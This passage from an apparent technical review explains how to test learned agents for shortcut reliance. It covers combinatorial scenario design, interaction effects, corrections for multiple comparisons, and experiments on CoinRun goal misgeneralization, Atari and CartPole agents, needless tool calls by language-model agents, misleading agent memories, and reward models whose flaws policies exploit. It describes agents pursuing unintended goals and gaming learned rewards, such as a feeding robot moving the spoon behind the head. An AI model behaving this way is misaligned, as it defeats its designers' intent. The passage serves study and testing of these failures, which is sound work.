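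The evidence is incomplete even for software. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and another NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive". Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events. This matters for agents because an episode is a sequence in which early actions change what the agent meets later. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, add that combinatorial tests can find bugs with indirect triggers only if those triggers are present during testing. For example, if a robot fails only when its battery is nearly empty, testing it on a full battery will miss the fault, even if the tests cover every combination of colour,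 position and size.

A programmer's mistake often sits in one branch of the code and shows up whenever the conditions for that branch hold. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a test set then needs to include a failing combination only once, whereas a learned model's behaviour depends on how often each combination appeared in its training data. In their pilot study with classical machine-learning methods, an uneven distribution of these combinations sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not always help.

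A neural network can also add up many weak signals, so that it fails only when many features conflict, and no particular pair causes the failure. For example, a version of the kitchen robot with ten spurious features might give an object five points for being a mug and one point for each spurious feature, then fetch whichever object has more points. The robot fetches the jug only if at least eight features conflict (8 points against 7). None of the six tests above contains more than six conflicts, so this robot would pass them all. One more scenario, in which all ten features conflict, would reveal the failure.

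Two experiments from 2026 appear to disagree about whether testing small combinations of changes is enough. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) varied the inputs to five classifiers in three ways, for example an image's brightness, zoom and motion blur, each at six levels including no change. Of the 216 possible tests, 91 involve at most two changes. They trained a simple statistical model on these 91 results and used it to predict the classifier's accuracy in the other 125, which involve all three. The prediction error was below 7% overall and below 11% where all three changes were strong.

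Wan and Wang obtained a much less favourable result for small sets of combinations. They described each of their 400 combinations by four factors: the kind and strength of the change to the photograph, and the kind and strength of the change to the wording. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of factor values found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions for the two Qwen models. With the same number of tests, running the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and choosing tests based on where other models had failed found about 80%. That last method needs extensive results for other models, which take a lot of resources to collect from scratch.

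The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Arif and colleagues predicted accuracy averaged over a thousand or more inputs, which changes fairly smoothly as conditions worsen. Wan and Wang looked for individual questions that fail under a few particular combinations, which a design covering pairs may not include. The second case is often the relevant one for scenario sets. Both studies used fairly small models and neither tested agents, so the largest number of features that must combine to make a learned agent fail is still unknown.

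With three or four suspected features, it is simplest to run all eight or sixteen cells. With ten, a sensible compromise is to cover every combination of three or four features and add a scenario in which all the features conflict. *STELLAR* (2026), which tests applications built on language models, uses 4-way coverage as a baseline for automated search. The all-conflict scenario should not replace the others, because a model can pass the strongest changes and still fail weaker ones. In Wan and Wang's experiment, one Qwen model failed under some weaker combination on 14.1% of the questions it passed under all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, and the other did so on 11.4%.

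### Effects and interactions

The simplest score is the difference in success rate between two cells that differ in one feature. For the shortcut robot, a colour conflict makes no difference when position agrees (99% success in both 000 and 100), but it lowers success by 94 percentage points when position conflicts (from 99% in 010 to 5% in 110).

The main effect of a feature is the average of these differences over all settings of the other features. Here colour and position each have a main effect of a 47-point loss, and size has no main effect. No cell shows a loss of 47 points, because the main effect averages two very different situations, just as average reward does. It should therefore not be reported alone.

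The interaction between colour and position is the difference between the two differences, here 94 − 0 = 94 points. (Some textbooks halve this number.) Each of the two differences uses only half the episodes, and subtracting one from the other adds their errors, so in a design with equal cells, estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect takes about four times as many episodes.

Whether two features interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose one change reduces success from 100% to 90% and another reduces it to 80%. If the losses add up, both together should give 70%. Arif and colleagues instead assume that the two changes cause failures independently and multiply the rates, which gives 72%. They then use a statistical test to compare observed results with this prediction. The two predictions are close here, but if each change halves the success rate, adding the losses gives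 0% and multiplying the rates gives 25%. For the shortcut robot in double conflicts, both methods give a prediction of about 99%, far above its 5% success rate.

Besides success rates, testers should record which object the robot reached for and keep the results for each kitchen. A 90% success rate in a cell can mean that the robot fails now and then in every kitchen, or that it always fails in two kitchens out of twenty. Wan and Wang found failures similarly concentrated in particular questions. About a fifth of the selected questions failed under two or more combinations. If the same number of questions had failed but each combination had carried the same small, independent risk, fewer than 5% would have failed under two or more.

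### Uncertainty and the worst observed cell

Twenty episodes are enough to detect a severe shortcut but too few to measure a mild one. If the robot succeeds once, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 1% to 24%. If it succeeds 18 times, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so a cell with a true rate of 85% would be hard to distinguish from one at 95%. These are Wilson intervals, which remain reliable for rates near 0 or 1.

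The more cells testers examine, the more likely it is that at least one will look bad by chance. With eight independent cells and a 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the cells, so each of the eight gets a 99.4% interval and the chance of any miss stays below 5%. The Holm correction, which serves the same purpose for significance tests, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) made 703 comparisons between combinations of model and prompt, of which 81 remained significant after Holm's correction. If there were no real differences, about 35 of the 703 would still be expected to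 look significant without a correction.

A related problem is that chance lowers the worst-cell score. Suppose that a robot has no shortcut and succeeds in exactly 90% of episodes in all eight cells. With twenty episodes per cell, the lowest of the eight observed success rates will average 79.8%. Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that a cell has at most *m* failures in twenty episodes. The probability that all eight cells have at most *m* failures is *F*(*m*)⁸, so the expected number of failures in the worst cell is the sum of 1 − *F*(*m*)⁸ over *m* from 0 to 19, which is 4.04. In 30% of such tests, at least one cell will score 75% or lower.

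This bias grows with the number of cells and shrinks with the number of episodes in each. The expected minimum falls to about 72% with 64 cells of 20 episodes and rises to about 87% with eight cells of 200, so worst-cell scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable. The simplest remedy is to rerun the worst cell with fresh episodes and report the new result, which is free of this bias because it wasn't used to choose the cell. A shortcut robot that scored 5% will score about 5% again, while a cell that scored low by chance will usually return to about 90%.

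### Ruling out other explanations

A low score in a conflict cell may have causes other than a shortcut. The robot may lack the skill for that scenario. For the same reason, Wan and Wang counted a combined failure only if the model had correctly answered the original question and both versions with a single change. The kitchen robot should similarly show that it can fetch a blue mug from the right-hand side when nothing else is on the counter.

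A stricter check leaves the mug unchanged and removes only the misleading cue. Suppose the robot fails when a blue mug stands on the right and a red jug on the left. Testers can replace the jug with one that is identical except for being blue. The mug is just as hard to see and grip as before, but colour no longer favours the jug. If the robot now succeeds, the jug's red colour was drawing it away. If it still fails, the cause could be the mug's position or appearance, and testers need further comparisons.

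An artificial scenario can also cause failures just because it looks strange. If testers painted the mug blue, the robot's camera may have trouble with the paint. To check this, they can use the same kind of paint to paint another mug red, the colour in the request. If the robot fails with the red mug too, the paint is a more likely explanation than the colour.

The correct action must be clear to people as well. A small jug with a handle might pass for a mug, in which case bringing it is hardly an error. Test designers can remove such cases by showing the scenarios to several people who don't know the test's purpose and dropping any they disagree on. The scoring needs checking too. In Wan and Wang's experiment, another language model graded most of the answers. When the researchers reviewed 71 recorded failures by hand, they confirmed 57 as valid combined failures. Four were correct answers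 that the grader should have accepted, and others involved disputes about synonyms, reference answers or format.

### Why a set loses value once it is trained on

Once developers add the eight cells to the training data, the colour rule no longer fits the data, but other wrong rules might. This is the identification problem from the previous section. For example, the robot could learn to recognise the particular blue mug used in the tests, or to avoid the particular jug. It would then pass all eight cells without having learned to fetch mugs in general.

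Training on conflicts is still a good way to repair a shortcut, as it was for Xing and colleagues' robot arm. But developers then need new scenarios to test the repair, with mugs, jugs and kitchens that are new to the robot. New colours would make the test stronger, because a robot that has only learned to ignore red may rely on yellow instead.

A scenario set can lose value even if none of its scenarios enter the training data. Suppose developers train ten versions of the robot, all with a true success rate of 90% in a certain cell, and keep the version that scores best there over twenty episodes. The chosen version will score about 98.6% on average, though it is no better than the others. Developers can avoid this by using one part of the set to choose between versions and keeping another part for a single final test.

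## Experiments with game-playing and simulated agents

Games and simulators suit scenario tests because a tester can start an episode in any state, change one feature and easily repeat the episode. The experiments in this section all used agents trained for a single game or task. In all of them, poor performance in an altered game could mean that the agent had relied on a spurious feature, or just that the altered game was harder. Each group of researchers dealt with this problem differently, and the strength of their evidence depends largely on how well they did so.

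### Unit tests in a cooperative cooking game

Knott and colleagues wrote their tests for a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns 20 points. The agents were meant to play alongside people, so they had to cope with unfamiliar partners and kitchen situations.

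The researchers wrote the tests in three steps. First, they listed situations that might cause trouble, such as a counter full of objects or a partner who stops playing. Second, they turned each situation into one or two cases in which a person could easily see what the agent should do, and dropped the few where the right behaviour was unclear. Third, they watched trained agents play, played against the agents' habits to find weaknesses, and wrote more tests based on what they saw. They developed this method on existing kitchens, then designed four new ones for the main experiments in case the method was too closely fitted to the old ones.

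The tests fall into three categories:

| Category | What the right behaviour depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State robustness (5 kinds of test) | The state of the kitchen, whoever the partner is | A finished soup is on the counter, and the agent should deliver it |
| Agent robustness (3 kinds) | What the partner is doing now | Both cooks hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it, so the agent should put its own down |
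| Agent robustness with memory (2 kinds) | What the partner has done so far | The partner has stopped moving, so the agent should take over its tasks |

An agent's score on a test was the share of 50 runs in which it succeeded. For comparison, the researchers computed a validation reward, the average reward an agent earned with 20 partners it had not trained with. Ten of these partners were neural networks that imitated human players, and ten were planning programs with human-like imperfections such as pauses and detours.

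None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers also ran a planning program at its most capable settings. It scored 86% on state robustness, 95% on agent robustness and 75% on agent robustness with memory. The trained agents' low scores were therefore not due to impossible tests, although it is fairer to compare them with these figures than with 100%. The 75% score is surprising because the program keeps almost no record of the past. An agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests without using memory, so a pass does not prove that it has the ability the test was meant to measure.

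The tests and the validation reward often gave conflicting results. In one experiment, the researchers started training episodes from varied states taken from recorded games between people. Test scores rose in almost every category, but the validation reward stayed level for agents trained with an imitation partner and fell for those trained with a planning partner. A developer who looked only at the reward would have seen no reason to keep the change. In one of the four kitchens, however, varied starts lowered the agent-robustness score of agents trained with a planning partner.

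The paper's appendix contains an even clearer disagreement between state tests and average validation scores. The best imitation networks passed 21% of the state tests, while planning programs fitted to human play passed 81%. Their average validation scores were 71.8 and 77.7, a difference of less than a third of the value of one soup.

Sometimes the two measures agreed. Training with a group of imitation partners instead of a single one improved both, and training with a group of planning partners left both unchanged or made them worse. Such agreement is expected when a change makes an agent better or worse at the game in general.

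Agents trained with a mixture of imitation and planning partners earned much more validation reward than agents trained with imitation partners alone, but did about equally well on the tests. The researchers think the reward was higher probably because the validation partners were also a mixture of the two types. The whole gain came from one kitchen, where the cooks must pass through a narrow corridor one at a time.

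These tests show when an agent fails, but they were not designed to identify the feature responsible. An agent that stops working when the counters are crowded may have learned a shortcut that crowding breaks, or it may never have learned how to act in crowded kitchens. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would need counterfactual pairs, such as the same kitchen with and without the extra plates.

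The study also does not compare its results with deployment. Knott and colleagues tried testing agents with real people early on, but people's play varied so much that useful results would have required very large samples. Varied starts improved how agents handled the listed situations, but we don't know whether people would have found those agents better partners.

### CoinRun and the separation of skill from goal

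Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent has to learn to handle obstacles in general. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test levels, they changed only the coin's position, placing it at random somewhere the agent could reach. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

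The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. They counted a failure of skill when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and measured these failures on levels like those in training. They counted goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of an unintended goal) when the agent reached the end without getting the coin, and measured it on levels with randomly placed coins. An average score would have combined the two, since neither earns a reward.

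This separation isn't perfect, because an agent that can reach a coin at the end of a level might still be unable to jump to one on a ledge halfway through. But agents of the same design learned to collect such coins when a few training levels contained them, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain most of the misses.

Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and it fell further as the share increased. The study normally trained agents on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000. An agent that missed the coin in all of them would lower its average reward by at most 0.2 points out of 10. A developer could easily overlook such a small loss, yet it was enough to change what the agent learned.

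The 2% figure does not hold generally. In the Waterbirds dataset, 5% of training images of each type of bird conflict with the background shortcut, and ordinary training still leaves a large gap between groups. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze game in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese. They first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then placed it at random within a region around that corner and enlarged the region in steps. The agent continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large. One plausible reason for the difference from the coin game is that a randomly placed coin is often far from the end of the level, whereas an agent that heads for the corner loses little when the cheese is only a few squares away.

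Because even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level touched the coin more often than this baseline, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

Moving the coin also did not show whether the agent had learned to run right or to head for the wall at the end, since both rules lead past the coin. The researchers therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits running right and rules out stopping at the wall.

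The agent was trained with a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy trained with the critic's help ran past the wall, so a tester who inferred the agent's goal by inspecting the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

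### Did training ever specify the goal?

The CoinRun agent arguably made no mistake. In training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every level, so the reward did not indicate which of the two its designers meant. Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They describe the training as underspecified and say that goal misgeneralization is then unavoidable unless the learning method happens to favour the intended rule.

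The objection is right about where the fault lies. The 2% experiment supports it, since the agents mostly learned the intended goal once the training levels distinguished it from the other one.

But whether the designers or the agent deserve the blame doesn't affect how many coins the agent collects, which is what matters to someone who wants to use it. The agent's behaviour depends far more on which direction is rightward than on where the coin is, so it will leave coins behind when they are in another direction.

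The objection also doesn't apply to every case. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region during training, heading for the corner earned less reward than heading for the cheese, but the agent still relied on location. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Because collecting keys earned no reward in itself, the agent was not choosing between two goals that had always earned the same. One can still call this a gap in the training levels, since none of them had keys to spare.

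### Comparing an agent with versions denied a feature

Training a second agent that cannot see the suspected feature can also show that an altered task is still solvable. If the second agent succeeds where the first fails, the task is solvable and the feature is a likely cause of the first agent's failure.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a shortcut that they had planted themselves. They used CartPole, a simple exercise in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. An episode's return, or total reward, is the number of time steps for which the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Four measurements describe the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight more inputs that encoded the best action during training, then replaced these eight with random noise for the test. A standard agent received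 all twelve inputs, while a control agent trained by the same basic method received only the original four. They repeated the experiment with a longer and a heavier pole:

| Pole | Standard agent, shortcut intact | Standard agent, shortcut replaced by noise | Control agent, shortcut intact | Control agent, shortcut replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
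| Three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The standard agent could see the four real measurements throughout, and the control agent's results show that these are enough to balance the pole, so missing information can't explain the standard agent's collapse. With the heavy pole, the wrong agent would also have won the usual comparison of average returns by a wide margin, as long as the shortcut held.

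The control agent never received the eight extra inputs, so replacing them could not affect its scores. The researchers also specified which inputs mattered, and developers of a real system often don't know this. The agent's steady scores confirm that nothing else about the task changed, but they don't show that it learned in a better way.

The reason the standard agent failed is also somewhat uncertain. Noise removes the hint about the best action, but it also gives the network unfamiliar values, which could disrupt its behaviour even if it relied on the hint only slightly. An analysis of which inputs mattered most found that the standard agent used both the real measurements and the planted ones, which supports the shortcut explanation. A more direct test would make the planted inputs consistently indicate the wrong action and record whether the agent follows them.

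Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, extend the idea to cases where testers do not know in advance which feature is spurious. Their method has four steps:

1. Testers select critical states, which the agent values more highly than any state it can reach in one action. These usually come just before a reward, for example when a taxi is about to drop off its passenger.
2. They train a single network with different sets of features hidden in different episodes. The result is a family of policies, one for each set of visible features.
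3. From each critical state, they create altered environments by setting one feature to a new value and leaving the others alone. They keep only those that lead to states the agent has hardly ever met. The measure of novelty is 1/√*n* for a state the agent has visited *n* times, and the threshold in the experiments was 0.9, so a state qualifies only if the agent has visited it at most once.
4. They run the original policy and the restricted ones for a few steps in each altered environment. If the original does much worse than one of the others, they conclude that it relied on a spurious feature. If all of them fail, the change may have made the task impossible, and they draw no such conclusion.

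In the first experiment, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. A description of the passenger nearly always matched the destination, and Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately trained a policy to rely on the description. They found 16 critical states and tested about nine alterations of each. The method flagged four states, the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. It flagged no pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. After they retrained the policy to use the destination once the passenger was on board, the method flagged no states.

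In the second experiment, a car learned to copy the vehicle in front instead of responding to the traffic light. The method flagged the state in which the light was red and the vehicle in front drove on. A version without information about what the vehicle in front was doing stopped correctly. But hiding that feature everywhere would not work, because the car needs it to avoid a collision when the light is green. The same feature can be causal in one state and spurious in another, so a single list of spurious features for a whole task may be too crude.

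Both experiments are small demonstrations in which the researchers knew what the method should find. They examined the flagged environments by hand. They trained only three restricted versions of the taxi agent and two of the car agent, plus one version of each that could see everything. With ten features, there would be 1,024 possible versions. Because the method changes one feature at a time, it can miss interactions such as the kitchen robot's double conflict.

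### Altered Atari games with people as the control

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used human players as their control. They changed Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory, mostly in ways that should make the games easier or equally hard. They tested agents on 32 alterations of 17 games, with 30 episodes per agent for each version. The agents had been trained only on the original games.

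For 15 of these games, they also recruited at least eight people per game. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes, and finally played one altered version for 15 minutes. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. The table shows five examples, with results for two widely used training algorithms, PPO and IMPALA:

| Game and alteration | PPO | IMPALA | People |
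|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

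Pong gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position indicates the ball's height. When the opponent stands still, the agent can see the ball as well as before, but the paddle no longer indicates the ball's height. Under this change, five of the six algorithms that learned from screen images went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA was the exception, so agents trained on this game do not inevitably depend on the opponent's position.

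The other drops have more than one possible explanation. In Breakout, PPO scored about the same when all the blocks turned red (413), but almost nothing when the paddle and ball turned red. A version of PPO that received the positions of objects without their colours was unaffected (259 before, 256 after). The original agent probably failed to detect the ball or paddle. This is a dependence on colour, but it is a different failure from detecting the ball and following the wrong rule.

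In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. Removing the enemies also removes a source of points, so part of the drop would occur with any agent that used to punch them. Delfosse and colleagues describe the agents' preference for fighting over the rescue as misalignment, but the game's scoring rewards fighting. The human scores show that plenty of points remained, and the agents collected almost none. The test doesn't show whether they relied on the enemies as a cue or never learned the way to the baby because fighting earned more points.

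The human comparison has weaknesses too. Everyone played the altered game last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. In Ms. Pac-Man, people also did worse, which suggests the new maze was no easier.

Percentages also make the contrast look larger than it is. Delfosse and colleagues report each player's change as a percentage of its original margin over a player that acts at random, which scores −20.62 in Pong. PPO fell from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 85%. People rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%. In the altered game, the agent was only slightly worse than people who had played for about half an hour. The agent lost most of its skill when the opponent stood still, but the experiment doesn't show that people play the altered game well.

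### How often the shortcut breaks

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how often the agent met the difficult situation. They replaced the planted inputs with noise in every CartPole test episode and drew a new position for the coin in every CoinRun test level. Delfosse and colleagues chose the 15 games for their human comparison partly because most agents did worse on the altered versions, so the proportion of games with a drop in performance is not an estimate of how common shortcuts are. A drop after a well-controlled change shows that behaviour depends on the changed feature, but how much harm this causes in real use also depends on how often the feature changes there.

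In the CartPole experiment with the heavy pole, the standard agent's return was 490 with the shortcut intact and 14 without it, while the control agent's was about 346 either way. If the shortcut breaks in a fraction *p* of episodes, the standard agent averages 490 − 476*p*, which is higher than the control agent's return until *p* reaches about 30%. With the normal pole, the control agent does better however often the shortcut breaks. Someone choosing between the two heavy-pole agents by average return would need to find out from the deployment environment how often the shortcut breaks there.

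## Experiments with language-model agents and learned rewards

Each game-playing agent learned a single task, whereas a language-model agent handles many kinds of task and also chooses between tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. A shortcut can affect just the choice of tool, as in the needless web search mentioned earlier.

### Needless searches in a tool-using agent

Yang and colleagues deliberately created such a shortcut. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 500 factual questions that benefit from a web search and 500 math questions that benefit from running Python code. The model could use either tool on any question, and the reward depended only on whether its final answer was correct.

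In the main experiments, the researchers attached a cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematical ones. One cue was a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, another was a tag reading "reference", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of them has any bearing on whether a question needs a search. After each training run, the researchers gave the model new mathematical questions with and without the cue. These are counterfactual pairs, so a rise in searches measures the cue's effect. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that were not part of this training:

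| Cue | Search rate, with cue | Search rate, without cue | Accuracy, with cue | Accuracy, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Reference tag | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Answer-format instruction | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

Mathematical questions with a cue form the conflict cell, because the cue points to a search that the question doesn't need. With the web-index tag, the search rate in this cell was 39 percentage points higher than without the tag, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower. A tester who built this scenario and scored it separately could still have missed the shortcut by looking only at final answers. The searches may not have caused even this small drop in accuracy, since the tag also lowered the untrained model's accuracy, from 90.0% to 86.6%.

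On GSM8K, ranking the three cues by lost accuracy gives the wrong order for their effect on searches. The answer-format instruction caused the largest loss of accuracy (11.8 points) but the smallest rise in searches (9.5 points). Because the loss is larger than the rise, needless searches probably don't explain all of it.

Testers therefore also need to score the choice of tool, by listing the acceptable tools for each scenario and counting calls to any others. A needless web search wastes only a little time and money, but the same method applies to tools that can do more harm, such as those that send messages or delete files.

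### Which cues became shortcuts

The web-index tag alone had little effect. A model trained on the same questions without any cue searched on 1.5% of GSM8K questions with the tag and 0.1% without it. The large increase appeared only after training linked the tag to questions that reward searching.

Three other cues did not become shortcuts. Yang and colleagues attached a notebook-cell header, the first line of a Python script or a tag reading "code" to the mathematical training questions, then counted Python calls on factual questions. The script line produced the largest increase, 5.2 points. But it also produced increases of 4.1 points in a model trained without cues and 3.4 points in the untrained model, so training with the line added very little.

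The researchers think the difference depends on how well the model had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on mathematical questions stayed between 45% and 50%. If running Python has not brought the agent more reward, training does little to make it link a cue with Python.

The code cues might have been weaker than the search cues, so the researchers swapped the two sets. Adding search cues to mathematical training questions did not clearly increase Python calls. Adding code cues to factual training questions raised the search rate on mathematical questions by at most 3.5 points. A strong shortcut therefore formed only when the model had learned the task and the cue's wording suggested the tool.

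The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about learning. The researchers changed the wording while keeping the task the same, but they did not vary how well the model learned a given task. Factual and mathematical questions also differ in subject, in the tool they require and in how much that tool helps. A more direct test would continue the mathematical training until accuracy improved, then check whether the code cues had become shortcuts.

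Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-format instruction indicated a factual question. When all the training questions with the instruction were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on new mathematical questions from the training source by 21.7 points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% were factual, and there was no increase at 70%. More than half of the effect therefore remained when 20% of the examples with the cue were conflicts, whereas in CoinRun 2% was enough to make a large difference.

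### Penalizing unnecessary tool calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, labeled unnecessary. A correct answer after one unnecessary search then received a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. In the experiment with the web-index tag, the search rate on GSM8K fell to 0.2% whether or not the tag was present, and accuracy with the tag was 92.8%.

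This method doesn't require anyone to identify the cue beforehand, because the second model judges only whether the question requires the tool. However, the published results for the penalty cover only mathematical questions. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good on these, so testers should also check that the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

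The study used one model, one training run per condition and artificial cues. The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the search rate rose with all three search cues and on both mathematical test sets. But the study doesn't show how often such shortcuts form in larger models or with ordinary training data.

### Misleading patterns in an agent's memory

An agent can also start relying on a spurious feature without further training. Many language-model agents store notes on earlier episodes and retrieve them when a new task looks similar, so a misleading pattern in the notes can influence later actions. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests this with four memory systems and four sets of tasks: household chores, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping.

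The study puts three kinds of pattern in the agent's memory. In the first, a recorded factor influences both the notes and the right action. For example, a heating task brings up notes that mention a microwave and also makes the microwave the right destination, so the agent may learn to go there whenever its notes mention one. In the second, a factor still influences both, but it is missing from the records.

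The third pattern, called collider bias, comes from choosing which episodes to store. Suppose the hypothetical kitchen robot stores an episode only if the mug was an unusual colour or the robot failed. Every stored episode with an ordinary red mug is then a failure, so red mugs appear to cause failure in the notes even if they don't.

The researchers used two checks to confirm that each pattern was spurious. The first asks whether a third factor *C* accounts for the whole association between a feature *X* and an outcome *Y*. For numerical variables, it uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after allowing for *C*:

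ρ(*X*,*Y* | *C*) = (ρ_XY − ρ_XC ρ_YC) / √((1 − ρ_XC²)(1 − ρ_YC²))

In the household tasks, the correlation between going to the fridge first and success was 0.62, but it fell to 0.03 after controlling for the type of task. A drop of this size would occur if going to the fridge first and success each had a correlation of 0.78 with *C*, because 0.78² is about 0.61, nearly all of the original 0.62.

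The second check changes the records. If *C* produces the association, the association should disappear when the researchers hold *C* fixed and be present when *C* varies. They replayed episodes in the household and science simulators. For conversations and shopping, a language model rewrote the relevant passage, and the researchers rejected edits that changed too much of the surrounding text or introduced a contradiction.

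In total, 21,972 patterns passed both required checks. But the first check counts a pattern as spurious when the remaining association is too small to distinguish from zero, which can also happen when there is too little data. The shopping tasks supplied 10,545 of the patterns from only 81 recorded episodes, so some may reflect real but modest effects. When the records lack the shared factor, the researchers cannot hold it fixed and have to use a measured proxy.

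On household tasks, the memory system A-Mem raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.6-27B from 51.9% to 76.3%. With A-Mem, the model also relied more on the planted patterns, and the study's "spurious reasoning ratio" for patterns with an unrecorded cause rose from 7.3% to 61.8%. Comparing these ratios exaggerates the danger of memory because the researchers planted the patterns only in memory, where an agent without memory never encountered them. A fairer control would be the same memory system with neutral notes in place of the misleading ones.

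The study also proposes a repair that removes what notes written at the same step have in common and ranks notes lower if their relevance seems to depend on that shared context. With another memory system, G-Memory, the repair lowered the ratio for unrecorded causes in household tasks from 57.6% to 38.3%, which is still high. Success on the ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. Removing a misleading note at retrieval may also be too late, because an agent that has acted on it can write the result back into memory.

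### When a learned reward contains the shortcut

In the experiments so far, the reward was a reliable measure of success on the final task. For goals such as "write a helpful answer", developers usually have no such measure. They instead train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

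P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. A policy then learns, by reinforcement learning, to produce answers with high scores. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. This is an average over pairs, so it can hide a shortcut in the same way as average reward.

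Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave an early demonstration with three simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward, used it to generate up to 52,326 preferences, and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
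|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so poor training of the policies does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, the reward model had learned to give higher scores for a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a short distance. The two measures match as long as the spoon stays in front of the face, as it did in successful training episodes. Beyond the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative, so the policy got a higher score by moving the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

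The weighted average from earlier helps explain the gap between accuracy and success. A conflict can have a very low frequency *p*ᵢ among the test pairs, but training a policy on the reward model makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so a rare behaviour that the reward model overrates can become common.

### Changing the style of an answer

Reward models for language models can rely on an answer's style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority vote as the standard for assessing the choices of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

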